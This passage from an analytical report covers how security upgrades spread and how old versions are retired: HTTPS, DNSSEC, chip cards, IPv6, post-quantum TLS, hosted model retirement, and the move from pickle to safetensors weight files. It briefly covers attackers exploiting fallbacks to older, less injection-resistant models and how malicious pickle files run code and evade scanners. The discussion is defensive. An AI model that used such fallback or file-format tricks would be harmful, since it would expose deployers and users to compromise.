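Thompson and colleagues also announced that Chrome would by default ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting with version 154, planned for October 2026. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week. In 2015, when most page loads were unencrypted, the same setting would have interrupted people constantly. An optional setting would reach far fewer people. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million Firefox users turned on a similar mode, and about a third later turned it off.

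### Why the credit is hard to divide

Free certificates lowered c, the warnings raised b, the hosts changed a default, and the federal order was a partial mandate. Browser makers also used bundling when they restricted some new features to HTTPS pages, as did Google when it gave encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search rankings. At least five of the seven remedies were therefore in use within about two years. Kerschbaumer and colleagues observe that HTTPS use in Firefox doubled between 2016 and 2019. They list several possible causes but do not try to separate them.

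More precise dates would not let us fully separate the remedies' effects, because the remedies depended on each other. Suppose a website gains nothing from HTTPS itself, a certificate costs it 3, and browser warnings would cost it 2 in lost business. With the warnings alone, it does not adopt HTTPS, because the certificate costs more than the lost business. If the certificate's price falls to 1 but there are no warnings, it still has no reason to adopt. With both changes it adopts, because paying 1 avoids a loss of 2. Since adoption requires both remedies, no division of the credit between them would be correct. Hosts probably also needed cheap certificates before they could make HTTPS the default, since a company with millions of customers could hardly have bought and installed a certificate for each by hand.

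Growth had also begun earlier. Felt and colleagues cite a study of a million popular sites, in which the number serving certificates rose 23% between 2012 and 2013. They also say that public attention to surveillance and tampering led many large websites to switch. Helme's comparison still suggests that free certificates helped, because growth became about four times as fast. But adoption often speeds up in its middle years without any new push, and free certificates became available to every website at once, so there is no comparison group.

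The size of the change also depends on how it is measured. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who run the same encrypted search and visit the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so one page load in ten uses HTTPS. The other reloads the search page between results, so half of that person's page loads use HTTPS. Real measurements differ too. Firefox's long-running measure put HTTPS at just over 80% of page loads at the end of 2024, while a more carefully defined measure gave 90.4% a few weeks later.

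Most of these figures come from Google, Mozilla and the founders of Let's Encrypt, all of whom promoted HTTPS. Independent scans and network traffic also show that adoption rose, but there is more reason for caution when these promoters credit their own projects for the rise.

### One organisation at both ends

SSH, a protocol for controlling a remote computer over an encrypted connection, needed far less help to be adopted. As with HTTPS, both computers must support it. But people mostly use SSH to reach computers that belong to their own organisation, whose administrators could install it on both ends and tell everyone to switch. The organisation then got nearly the full benefit, whether or not anyone else had adopted it.

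Ozment and Schechter draw here on a 2003 case study by Rosasco and Larochelle, who concluded that network effects had not significantly impeded SSH. Switching took little effort because the new command worked much like the ones it replaced. Administrators also feared the theft of passwords from network traffic, so b was high from the start. SSH also partly solved the problem of telling an attack from an old system. The user's software records which computers have proved their identity before and checks that they do so again. This works when people return to the same few machines, but it doesn't protect them on a first visit.

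Adoption inside organisations doesn't always spread beyond them. IPsec, a standard that can encrypt any internet traffic, came to be used mainly in private networks that connect employees to their employer. The employer gives its staff the keys for a single server, and nobody outside the organisation benefits. Fax machines were different because a machine bought to reach a company's other offices could also reach its customers.

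### Signed addresses and signed routes

Computers use the internet's domain name system, a directory, to look up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory so that a visitor's software can detect when an attacker has supplied a false address. It works only if the holder of the name signs its records, the organisations above the name in the directory, such as the registry that runs .com, sign theirs, and software on the visitor's side checks the signatures.

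Each group had a reason to wait before adopting DNSSEC. Ozment and Schechter expected the companies that sell domain names to add support only when customers asked for it, and few end users understood enough to ask. One estimate suggested that a registry would need two to three times its existing bandwidth. VeriSign, the registry for .com, also sold web certificates, and some researchers thought DNSSEC would become a substitute for them.

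Ozment and Schechter were nonetheless fairly optimistic in 2006. The US government was considering requiring some of its agencies to adopt DNSSEC and was already funding free software, and other technologies that depended on DNSSEC could make it more attractive. Ozment and Schechter expected that, together, these would lead most of those who would benefit from DNSSEC to adopt it, though they were unsure how fast. Twenty years later, Bucknall and colleagues put adoption in single digits and attribute this partly to collective action problems.

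DNSSEC adoption may have been disappointing partly because websites could get the benefit of one of the proposed bundles without it. Ozment and Schechter hoped that websites would adopt DNSSEC in order to use signed directory records to tell browsers to contact them only over HTTPS. Websites later gained another way to do this, called HSTS, in which the site sends the instruction directly to the browser. Browsers also carry a built-in list of slightly over 106,000 names to which the instruction applies. When Firefox switches a page load from HTTP to HTTPS, HSTS is the reason in 62.4% of cases, and a newer directory record with a similar purpose is the reason in 1.3%. The spread of HTTPS probably reduced the value of DNSSEC further, because a browser that reaches a false address will usually detect that the certificate is wrong.

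RPKI has been adopted more widely than DNSSEC. Networks tell each other which internet addresses they can reach, and nothing in the original protocol stops one network from announcing addresses that belong to another. RPKI provides signed records of who may announce which addresses. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it has only recently reached 50% coverage, after similar organisational difficulties. Coverage does not measure how many networks reject false announcements, so the protection may be lower. RPKI may be ahead of DNSSEC partly because there are far fewer network operators than holders of internet names, and a single large operator can cover many addresses.

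### Charging the party that has not upgraded

American payment cards long relied on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a counterfeit card. A chip is much harder to copy, but it protects a purchase only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. Before October 2015, the issuing bank generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, so a shop that bought new terminals was paying mainly to protect the banks.

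In October 2015, the card networks shifted losses from counterfeit card fraud to the shop's side when the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could not read chips. The bank still paid if it had not issued a chip card and the shop could read them.

Suppose counterfeiting costs a bank 5, spread evenly over all shops, and a share m of shops can read chips. Under the old rule, issuing chip cards saved the bank 5m, which was almost nothing while few shops could read them. Under the new rule, it saves the bank 5 whatever m is, because either the chip prevents the fraud or the shop bears the loss. The bank therefore no longer has to wait for shops. A new terminal used to bring a shop almost no benefit, but the benefit now grows with the share of customers' cards that have chips, so shops have a reason to install terminals once banks have issued chip cards.

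A liability rule differs from an ordinary fine because the charge depends on the harm. A shop that rarely sees a counterfeit card can sensibly keep its old terminal, while one that sells expensive electronics needs to replace its terminal soon. But the rule needs someone who can trace a loss to a particular transaction and has authority over both parties. The card networks could trace losses through their records and had authority through their contracts.

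The chip also protected only purchases made with the physical card. Thieves could still use stolen card numbers online, and card fraud in the United States shifted towards online purchases. A fall in counterfeit fraud in shops therefore overstates the total saving. The benefit of any measure that blocks one method of abuse but not a similar one can be overstated in the same way.

### Fast cases, slow cases and missing cases

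Where adoption was fast, at least one party could act without waiting for the other. An organisation adopting SSH controlled both ends of the connection, browsers already supported HTTPS when Let's Encrypt opened, and the liability rule rewarded banks for issuing chip cards before shops were ready. With DNSSEC, neither party could usefully start alone, because signing and checking help only when both are done.

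The work required of each adopter also mattered. Switching to SSH or Let's Encrypt took little work, whereas the card companies' rule left merchants to handle certificates entirely on their own and so did not make adoption easier for other websites. Consequences for not adopting seem to matter as well. Browsers now show a warning for a website without HTTPS, but they open a name without DNSSEC just as they open a signed one. Finally, a few browser makers and hosting companies could change the situation of millions of websites at once. These conditions mostly occurred together, and there are too few cases to tell which of them are indispensable.

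Another problem is that people write histories of technologies that succeeded, and a remedy that appears in most success stories may be just as common among failures. Suppose that 9 of 10 successful security technologies had free tools, as did 81 of 90 that failed. The success rate is then 10% both with free tools (9 of 90) and without them (1 of 10), but someone who read only about the 10 successes would conclude that free tools are close to essential.

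DNSSEC is valuable evidence because its promoters used or planned several of the remedies that later accompanied the growth of HTTPS, including free software and a government requirement, yet adoption remained low. Whether a technology counts as a success also depends on the date of the assessment. In 2014, about twenty years after its introduction, HTTPS would have counted as a failure, and the card companies' mandate would have counted as a remedy that does not work.

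## Running the old and new versions in parallel

Website owners could adopt HTTPS one at a time because browsers still opened unencrypted pages. This is an example of parallel operation, which means supporting the old and new versions at the same time so that each party can switch when it is ready. If one party to a connection lacks the new version, both fall back to the old one. Early adopters can therefore still connect to everyone they could before, which removes one of the main disadvantages of going first. But an attacker can sometimes force this fallback even when both parties have the new version, so the new version may protect very few people until the old one is gone.

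### From publication to removal

A complete transition goes through six stages. In the table, a service introduces a protected way for other companies' programs to connect to it.

| Stage | What happens | Who pays | Which connections have protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | The service offers the new version beside the old one | The service, which now maintains both | None yet |
| Accept both | Programs add the new version and keep the old one | The programs' developers | Those where someone chooses the new version |
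| Prefer the new | Both ends use the new version whenever they share it | Whoever repairs the connections that break | Those between upgraded parties, unless an attacker forces the fallback |
| Warn | Software alerts people who are using the old version | Parties that haven't upgraded, in complaints and lost business | A few more, if people heed the warnings |
| Refuse | One end rejects the old version, which is the cut-off | Late adopters, and whoever loses contact with them | All that still go through |
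| Remove | Developers delete the old version's code | The developers, once | The same, and no setting can bring the old version back |

Adopters carry the burden of the first three stages, and from the warnings onwards more of it falls on parties that have not upgraded. Many transitions slow down just before the warnings, because everything works by the third stage and the next step would annoy customers. But the cost and risk of maintaining two versions continue. Bucknall and colleagues point out that continued support for deprecated versions can create new ways to attack a system.

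### Two copies, a negotiation or a translator

One way to run both versions is to publish two copies, as when a developer posts the same model weights in an old and a new file format. The publisher and recipient don't need to contact each other, because the recipient's software uses whichever copy it can read. But the publisher may not know who still depends on the old copy, which makes it hard to decide when to withdraw it.

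Two connected programs can instead agree on which version to use. In TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, the program that opens the connection lists the methods it supports, and the server chooses one that it also supports. Each connection can then use the best method both support, and nobody has to keep a list of who has upgraded.

When two parties share no version, an intermediary can translate between them. Neither has to upgrade immediately, but the intermediary is another machine that can fail or become overloaded. Translation also limits the protection, because the intermediary cannot supply a signature that the sender never made. It can only add its own, which proves that the message passed through the intermediary.

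The alternative to all three is to switch everyone over on a single day. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on one day in 1967, because drivers could not safely use both sides during a transition. This avoids running two versions and leaves no fallback for an attacker to exploit, but everyone has to be ready at once. If each of 200 organisations independently has a 99% chance of being ready on the day, the chance that all of them are is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

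### The receiver's choice

Authentication, which lets the receiver of a message verify who sent it, is especially hard to introduce gradually. Ozment and Schechter give an example from email. Bob checks signatures, and he receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. He cannot tell from the message whether Alice signs her mail. If she signs all of it, the message is a forgery and he should reject it. If she has never adopted signing, the message may be genuine, and she expects him to read it.

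If Bob accepts all unsigned mail, he gives up most of the benefit of checking signatures, because a forger can just leave the signature off. But if he rejects it all, he loses mail from every honest sender who has not upgraded.

Suppose that rejecting unsigned mail is worth 2 to a receiver because it stops forgeries. It also costs the receiver 20u, where u is the share of honest mail that is still unsigned. Rejecting pays only if

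20u < 2, which means u < 0.1.

Receivers therefore keep accepting unsigned mail until more than 90% of legitimate mail is signed. If that share grew by ten percentage points a year from zero, the scheme would stop almost no forgeries for nine years, then nearly all of them once receivers began refusing unsigned mail. Senders have little reason to sign during those nine years, so the share might never reach 90%.

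But receivers differ. A bank for which rejecting forgeries is worth 8 could start requiring signatures while 40% of honest mail was still unsigned. Anyone who writes to the bank would then have a reason to sign, which would lower u for other receivers.

Bob could also start earlier if he had a trustworthy way to learn who signs. Once he knows that Alice always signs, he can reject unsigned messages in her name and still accept them from other people. If half of all forgeries used the names of known signers, he would gain 1 and lose no honest mail. The gain would shrink as forgers switched to other names, but the people with those names would then have more reason to sign. Ozment and Schechter suggest that Bob might telephone Alice to ask, and note that the internet had no general, secure way to find out. Such a method later appeared for one protocol, when websites became able to tell browsers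 to contact them only over HTTPS.

### Downgrade and opportunistic security

In a downgrade, an attacker uses the fallback to the old version to avoid the new version's protection. Email between mail servers has long been vulnerable to this. The receiving server announces that it supports encryption, and the sending server then encrypts the message. But the announcement travels unprotected, so an attacker on the path can delete it. The sending server then treats the receiving server as an old machine and sends the message unencrypted. An AI agent has the same weakness if it falls back to an unrestricted password when a service seems not to support limited credentials.

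Dukhovni (2014), in *Opportunistic Security*, proposes treating no protection as the starting point and anything more as an improvement. Under this proposal, two machines should encrypt whenever both can, and also verify identity if they have a reliable way to do so. Dukhovni argues that refusing to communicate without full protection has often left people with no protection at all. When strict security prevents users from connecting, operators tend to turn it off, which makes all the traffic readable.

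The argument depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who only records traffic cannot delete a server's announcement that it supports encryption, so every encrypted connection is a gain. If half of senders and half of receivers have upgraded, and they contact each other at random, a quarter of connections are safe from such an eavesdropper. An attacker who can alter traffic can delete the announcement, so that quarter may have no protection. Dukhovni accepts this risk but adds that constant active attacks on everybody are much more likely to be noticed than silent recording. By 2014, reports from several large providers suggested that most email between servers was encrypted.

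Dukhovni's proposal has limits that answer some obvious objections. Any explicit policy that demands full protection takes precedence, and software must not present encryption without an identity check as if it included one. Dukhovni also criticises mail servers that sent messages unencrypted when they could not verify the other machine's identity, because encryption was clearly still possible. Falling back after a technical failure is more defensible, since faulty software causes such failures more often than attacks do.

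The proposal also lets senders treat upgraded machines more strictly. A mail server can publish a signed directory record of its key, and senders that find the record then insist on encryption and an identity check for that server only. This solves Bob's problem, but the record depends on DNSSEC, which few domain holders have adopted. For everyone else, Dukhovni suggests that encryption might become compulsory once all but a negligible fraction of machines support it. The proposal doesn't specify who should decide when that point has come, which may be the hardest part in practice.

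### The ARPANET's year of overlap

The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, changed protocols with a firm end date for the old one. Its original protocol, NCP, was designed for a single uniform network and could not accommodate the radio and satellite networks that its sponsor, the US Defense Department's research agency ARPA, was building. The replacement, TCP/IP, could connect different kinds of networks. The ARPANET permanently disabled NCP on 1 January 1983.

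The network ran the old and new protocols in parallel for more than a year before the switch-over date. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP transition plan*, told every organisation on the network to start converting its machines by January 1982 and to finish by November. New machines were to use only TCP/IP. He expected most old ones to run both protocols for a while, with relay machines translating for pairs that had none in common. The relays were awkward to use, because a user who wanted to fetch a file had to log in to the relay, copy the file there with one protocol, and then copy it home with the other. Cerf (1980), in *Mail Transition Plan*, had already proposed a shared table that marked which protocol each machine used, so a sender would not have to guess.

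Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of machines with only NCP by the number with only TCP/IP. In his projection, which he called "rather speculative", the product peaked in September 1982 at 85 × 45 = 3,825. It would have been 10,000 if the original 200 machines had split evenly between the protocols, with none running both. By 31 December it would be zero, because 170 machines would have both protocols and 80 would have only TCP/IP. The cut-off was supposed to come when nobody needed NCP any more.

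The network was not quite as ready as the plan required. In *Who Talks TCP?*, Smallberg (1983) tested the listed machines about seven weeks after the cut-off. Of the 234 that claimed to offer remote login over TCP, 181 accepted a connection. Another 29 were down, possibly for reasons unrelated to the protocol.

The ARPANET had only a couple of hundred machines and a sponsor with the authority to set a cut-off date. TCP/IP also gave adopters access to new networks, so they could benefit before the cut-off. A later attempt to replace TCP/IP involved a much larger network and offered no similar early benefit. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, the European Community and major computer makers backed a rival set of protocols called OSI in the 1980s. By the early 1990s, many of the committees designing OSI were coordinating by email over TCP/IP, and the official mandates for OSI later faded.

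### IPv6 without an end date

TCP/IP later needed an upgrade too. The version in general use, IPv4, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for all the devices now online. IPv6, standardised in 1998, allows far more. A device that supports only IPv4 cannot communicate directly with one that supports only IPv6, so most networks that add IPv6 also keep IPv4.

They are still doing so 28 years later. According to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), IPv6 carried 29.5% of the web requests, including automated traffic, that the network company Cloudflare handled in the third quarter of 2026, down from 31.3% a year earlier. IPv6's share is nearer half when measured by users rather than requests. According to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*, IPv6's share of requests that could have used either version in 2025 was over two-thirds in India, compared with less than a third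 worldwide.

The fallback to IPv4 works so well that it weakens the reason to switch. A website that adds IPv6 gains few visitors, because nearly everyone can still reach it over IPv4. Home routers also let many devices share one IPv4 address, which has eased the address shortage. An operator that dropped IPv4 would save money but lose every visitor who can't use IPv6. The operator faces the same choice as Bob. With the numbers from the email example, dropping IPv4 would be worthwhile only once fewer than 10% of visitors depended on it.

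No organisation has authority over enough of the internet to set a cut-off for IPv4, as ARPA's managers could for the old protocol on their network. IPv6 therefore illustrates the risk of running two versions in parallel with no planned end. It is weaker evidence about safety measures, because its main purpose is to provide more addresses and attackers gain little from the delay in adopting it.

### Post-quantum key exchange

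Two computers have to agree on a secret key before they can encrypt their traffic. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the traditional methods of doing this. Nobody has built one, but an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later if one is built. Browsers and servers have therefore begun to use hybrid key exchange, which combines a traditional method with a newer one designed to resist quantum computers, so that an attacker has to break both. This precaution has already proved sensible. *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later* (Ristic, 2026) reports that researchers broke one of the newer methods three years after Google and Cloudflare began testing it in hybrid form.

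Hybrid key exchange has been adopted much faster than IPv6. Cloudflare, which relays traffic between visitors and many websites, turned it on by default in October 2022. By 2025 it covered 52% of traffic, and heise online attributes the growth to browser updates. The latest figure, from Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, is 73% of browser connections started by people. TechnologyChecker, which includes automated traffic, reports 57.3% of requests for the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier.

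These figures cover only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. A second connection runs from Cloudflare to the website's own server (the origin server), and only 18% of origin servers support the new method. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since one counts connections and the other counts servers, but the gap is large. The number of people who have to act probably explains much of it. A few browser makers and Cloudflare can upgrade the first connection for millions of people without their noticing, while the second depends on millions of website operators, each with its own software and schedule.

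The origin connections also show that moving from accepting a new version to preferring it can take a lot of work. Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit explain in *Automatic Key Exchange* that Cloudflare has to send material for one method in its first message, before it knows what the server supports. The hybrid material is 1,216 bytes, compared with 32 for the usual traditional method, so the message no longer fits in a single network packet. In an earlier test, about 0.34% of the servers scanned failed to connect when they received the hybrid material first.

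For years Cloudflare therefore listed the hybrid method as available but sent the traditional material first. To use the hybrid method, a server had to make Cloudflare start again, which added a round trip. Many servers that supported both methods accepted the traditional one.

Cloudflare now tests each server in advance and uses the hybrid method first where the test succeeds. It introduces the change gradually, starting with a small share of traffic, and reverses it if retries increase. About 33% of the domains enrolled so far have moved to the hybrid method, and 64% have stayed with the usual traditional one. The share of post-quantum connections that avoid the additional round trip rose from zero to 99.2%. These are Cloudflare's measurements of its own product, but they show that an intermediary can increase the use of a new version without persuading anybody to install it.

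The immediate threat is an eavesdropper who records traffic, so each connection that uses the hybrid method gains protection right away. To strip the hybrid offer out of a TLS connection today, an attacker would have to forge the server's signature over the opening messages.

Suppose a server has a traditional certificate for old clients and a post-quantum one for new clients. An attacker with a quantum computer could remove the post-quantum offer and present a forged traditional certificate, which Cloudflare would accept as a normal fallback. Adding the new certificates is therefore not enough. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that operators must also disable the old cryptography and replace any secrets it exposed.

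Ahmad and colleagues plan to use the same tests to find servers that support the new certificates. They would turn off the fallback only for those servers, and only where the customer wants strict protection, so servers that have not upgraded would keep working. A customer who required hybrid key exchange from a server without it would lose all its TLS 1.3 connections, so knowing who has upgraded matters here as much as it did for Bob. Cloudflare (2026) has since moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, because AI-accelerated research has made the move more urgent.

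### Retiring hosted model versions

Providers of hosted AI models also run old and new versions in parallel. Deployers specify a version in each request, so they can keep a product on a familiar model after a newer one appears. The provider later announces a retirement date, after which requests for the old version fail. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI has given varying notice, with a year for one version of GPT-4 in June 2024 but three months for a preview of GPT-4.5 in April 2025.

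During the overlap, the provider pays to keep the old model running, while the deployer pays for the move, because a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. Lyft, for example, would want to check that its support assistant still handled reports of missing earnings correctly. A deployer whose product works has little reason to switch early, particularly if the new version's safeguards mostly protect other people.

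When a deployer stays on the old version, its users do not benefit from the provider's newer training. Suppose prompt injections succeed 50% of the time against the old model and 20% against the new one, and that 90% of use has moved to the new model. The average success rate is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%, close to the 20% expected if everyone had moved. But an attacker who can find out which products still run the old model will target those and succeed half the time.

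Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent during the overlap. Someone who wants help with fraud and can send requests directly to the provider can choose whichever version refuses less, so the stronger refusals do little to stop them until the provider withdraws the old model. But each deployer that upgrades immediately reduces the harm its own users suffer from ordinary mistakes. Partial adoption of email encryption likewise helps unless the attacker can choose the version.

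A hosted provider can narrow the gap before the retirement date by closing the old version to new customers, or by screening requests to both versions with the same up-to-date filter. It should also check that the new version is safer for the uses in question, since a more capable model may resist prompt injections better and still be more useful to a criminal. Deployers can also create a gap if their software switches to an older model whenever the newer one is overloaded or declines a request. An attacker may be able to trigger that switch on purpose.

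A long notice period before the old version is retired prolongs the exposure, while a short one can break products or drive customers to a competitor. A provider of a hosted model can at least enforce the date it chooses, as the ARPANET's managers could, because every request passes through computers that it or its hosting partner controls. A provider that releases weights for download can publish a safer version and take the old one off its own page, but copies already downloaded will go on working.

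## Replacing unsafe file formats for model weights

Providers that release weights for download have been slow to stop using pickle, an unsafe format that most developers once used for saving models. A safe replacement, safetensors, has existed since September 2022, but in March 2025 more than a fifth of the popular models on Hugging Face were still available only as pickle files.

### How a pickle file runs code

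Developers have to save a trained model's weights to a file before anyone can share them. Python's built-in tool for this is the pickle module, and PyTorch, the main software library for developing models, uses it by default. Pickle can save almost any Python object, not only numbers, which makes it convenient but also dangerous.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order to rebuild a saved object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the instructions that matter for security are those that import a function by name and REDUCE, which calls that function with arguments supplied by the file. A harmless file uses them to rebuild objects such as tables of numbers, but a file can name any function that Python can find. Although an attacker can't store a new function in the file, they can import Python's built-in "exec" function, which runs text as code,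 and supply a program as text.

In Hugging Face's demonstration, the altered file runs the added code and then returns the original data, so loading appears normal. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes an example model file whose first instructions delete everything on the computer. Real attacks are usually less conspicuous. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious models on Hugging Face have stolen credentials and opened connections that let an attacker control the machine.

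Hugging Face scans every uploaded file, lists the functions each pickle file imports and highlights the suspicious ones, but warns that the scan is not foolproof. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. One used dangerous functions the scanners had missed, and the other reached forbidden functions indirectly.

### What safetensors leaves out

A safetensors file contains no instructions to execute. Its first eight bytes give the length of the header, a short piece of structured text that lists the name and data type of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers, which loading software copies into memory without needing to call any function specified in the file.

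The format cannot store the model's architecture or custom Python objects, so the program that loads the weights has to supply them. It also makes only the loading safe. The weights may still belong to a model trained to misbehave, and a repository can contain other files that include code.

Providers and deployers must both change for deployers to get usable models in files that cannot run code. If a provider publishes its model only in safetensors but a deployer's software still opens pickle files, an attacker can offer the deployer a malicious pickle file, either by uploading an attractive model or by taking over an account that can change the provider's files. If the deployer's software refuses pickle files but the provider publishes only those, the deployer is safe from this attack but cannot use the model.

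Deployers depend less on providers for safe file formats than for signatures, because they have a partial substitute. PyTorch can now open many pickle files under restrictions that block hidden code, even if the provider has done nothing.

### Reading the new format before writing it

Hugging Face, which released safetensors, was well placed to spread it because it runs the largest public collection of models and develops Transformers, a widely used library for loading and saving them. Six days after the release, one person added safetensors files to the repositories of two well-known language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Casey and colleagues found that this person belonged to both organisations that owned the repositories and had worked on the format, so this early adoption is weak evidence of what other providers wanted.

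By November 2022, Hugging Face was also running a conversion service. Anyone can enter the address of a public repository that contains a PyTorch file, even if they have no connection with the model. The service makes a safetensors copy and sends the repository's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can merge (accept) or ignore. In 2024, security researchers found that the converter was vulnerable to attack.

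Before making safetensors the default, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an audit from the security firm Trail of Bits, which reported in 2023. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but they did find imprecise passages in the specification and missing checks that allowed polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. The developers fixed both problems. This summary comes from the organisations that commissioned the audit, but they also published the full report.

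The three organisations then planned to change the default in stages. Transformers already chose the safetensors copy of a model if the user had installed the safetensors library. The next step was to install that library with every copy of Transformers, so that people could read the new format without deciding to adopt it. Transformers would start saving models in safetensors some months later, when enough users could open them. In a code review discussion on GitHub, one participant called it a good first step that Transformers would now load safetensors but still save in the old format.

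Because of this order, providers did not have to wait for deployers. By the time a provider's software wrote safetensors files, most Transformers users could presumably read them, much as browsers could already open HTTPS pages when free certificates appeared.

Before Transformers changed its default format for saving models, the default could undo a provider's choice of safetensors. In the forum thread *Why does Hugging Face's push_to_hub convert saved models to .bin*, a user had a model in safetensors, but the upload function converted it back to .bin files, the usual form for pickled weights. A later code change, recorded in GitLink's *Safetensors serialization by default*, made Transformers save in safetensors unless the user asked for the old format.

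### PyTorch restricts its own loader

The change in Transformers did not reach providers who saved their models directly with PyTorch. PyTorch's developers instead changed how files are loaded, adding an optional restricted loader in version 1.13, released in late 2022. It carries out a pickle file's instructions only if they use functions from a short approved list, mainly those needed to rebuild plain tables of numbers, so a file that tries to import "exec" produces an error.

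The restriction was off by default for about two years. PyTorch began to warn users of a change in version 2.4 and turned the restriction on by default in version 2.6. (Kellas and colleagues date version 2.6 to November 2024, though that may be when the change reached PyTorch's nightly test builds.)

In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki told users that files containing only plain tables of numbers would load as before, but files containing a whole model object would fail unless the user switched the restriction off. For files with certain other contents, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, users would have to approve the additional functions themselves, with help from the error message. The developer promised only an incremental improvement in safety. As a recent example of the danger, the developer cited an attack on a large training cluster by a ByteDance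 intern, who had inserted code into saved model files.

Some deployers had turned the restriction on early and were less safe than they thought. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, had used it to fix a vulnerability that let a malicious model run code. According to Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, the fix did not work on PyTorch versions before 2.6. Cyrilvallez's *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue* later made Transformers require PyTorch 2.6 or newer to open pickle files.

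A developer who had converted every weight file to safetensors could still have been exposed to arbitrary code execution when using Transformers to resume training from someone else's files. To resume an interrupted run, the library reloads several saved files, including one that holds the state of the random number generator. The code that opened this file relied on a safeguard that did nothing in PyTorch versions before 2.6. The developers fixed the code in January 2026 (SemanticDiff, *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*), and a public advisory followed in April (GitLab, *CVE-2026-1839*, 2026).

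### What Transformers 5 refuses

Transformers 5.0.0, released on 26 January 2026 according to overctrl's *release notes* (2026), removed the option to save weights as pickle. In *The Breaking Change*, the developer alm0stsurely (2026) describes how this broke the export function of LlamaFactory, a popular program for adapting language models, because LlamaFactory still passed the old option to Transformers. The fix passes the option only to earlier versions of Transformers. Users with Transformers 5 who ask LlamaFactory for pickle will presumably get safetensors instead.

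alm0stsurely concludes that safety is no longer optional, but this is true only of saving. The list of breaking changes in *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, a copy of the release notes, mentions no refusal to load pickled weights. Notes on a later version, collected by DepScope, describe a change in how the library treats some .bin files, which implies that it still opens them. In terms of the stages of parallel operation, Transformers has reached the cut-off for writing pickle but not for reading it.

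Users may still have trouble with pickle-only models. In *model weight issue*, krupali4655 reports that one such model stopped loading at 0% with Transformers 5 and PyTorch 2.6, and blames a security block on .bin files. That explanation is doubtful, because Transformers allows .bin files to be loaded with PyTorch 2.6. Still, the repository had no safetensors copy to try instead.

On 8 April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, the industry body that also hosts PyTorch. Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) calls safetensors one of the most widely adopted formats of its kind but gives no figures. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* says that existing models will work as before and that the two projects are working towards using safetensors inside PyTorch. This integration would probably matter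 more than the change of host, because it could reach providers who save their models without Transformers.

### How older projects responded

Casey and colleagues studied projects older than safetensors. In August 2024 they obtained a list of 996,939 model repositories on Hugging Face. They kept those that dated from before September 2022, were last modified in 2024 and contained at least one saved model. This left 1,032 that they could access. They then went through each repository's history and identified the format of the model files from their contents.

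The histories contained 4,889 changes involving model files, of which 418 added safetensors. In 95.7% of those 418, the owner had merged a proposal from the conversion service. Most of the rest date from after November 2023. This would fit with the change of default in Transformers, which was planned for a few months after the audit, but Casey and colleagues did not test the connection.

The paper reports that 394 of the converted repositories, or 98.7%, kept their old PyTorch files. This implies that about 399 repositories, or 39% of the sample, had converted.

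The sample cannot show how most models on Hugging Face came to use safetensors. It contains about 0.1% of the repositories and excludes every project that began after the format was created, so it misses all those that have used safetensors from the start.

The 39% is probably too high even for older projects, because merging a conversion proposal counts as a modification. A project abandoned in 2021 would enter the sample if its owner came back in 2024 just to merge a proposal, but not otherwise. This could matter a good deal, since 131 of the conversions, about a third, took place on a single day in March 2024. Casey and colleagues suspect that a new version of the converter caused that spike but found no direct evidence.

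They also collected the conversion service's proposals across 35,094 repositories, both active and inactive. Owners had merged only 13.9% of the proposals, and 83.5% were still open. These figures are compatible with the 95.7% because old projects that switched nearly always did so through the service, even though most owners who received a proposal did not act on it.

A proposal may still be open because its owner has moved on and never saw it, rather than because the owner rejected it. Who made the proposal also seems to matter. Owners had merged 93% of those from Hugging Face's staff, whereas 84.3% of those from other people were still open. Casey and colleagues infer that developers outside the company either don't trust the converter or don't want to use it. But staff may have chosen active projects, or projects whose owners they knew. The share of proposals merged rose from 12.7% in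 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, so attitudes or the mix of projects may have been changing.

Some owners had good reason to hesitate. Casey and colleagues read the 27 proposals that had at least two comments from people, and found that a major concern was whether the converted model still worked properly. Some developers reported corrupted files or models that crashed on loading. In one case, the converted file gave the output of the ordinary model instead of the refined version. These complaints are unverified and come from a tiny share of the proposals, so they don't show how often conversion fails, but they explain why an owner might want to run tests before merging.

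### What popular repositories contained in March 2025

Kellas and colleagues measured the file formats of popular models, including new ones, at ten points over about two years. They examined repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, which grew in number from 2,296 at the first point to 16,661 at the last, in March 2025. That month, 44.9% of them contained pickle files. About 21% contained models only in pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

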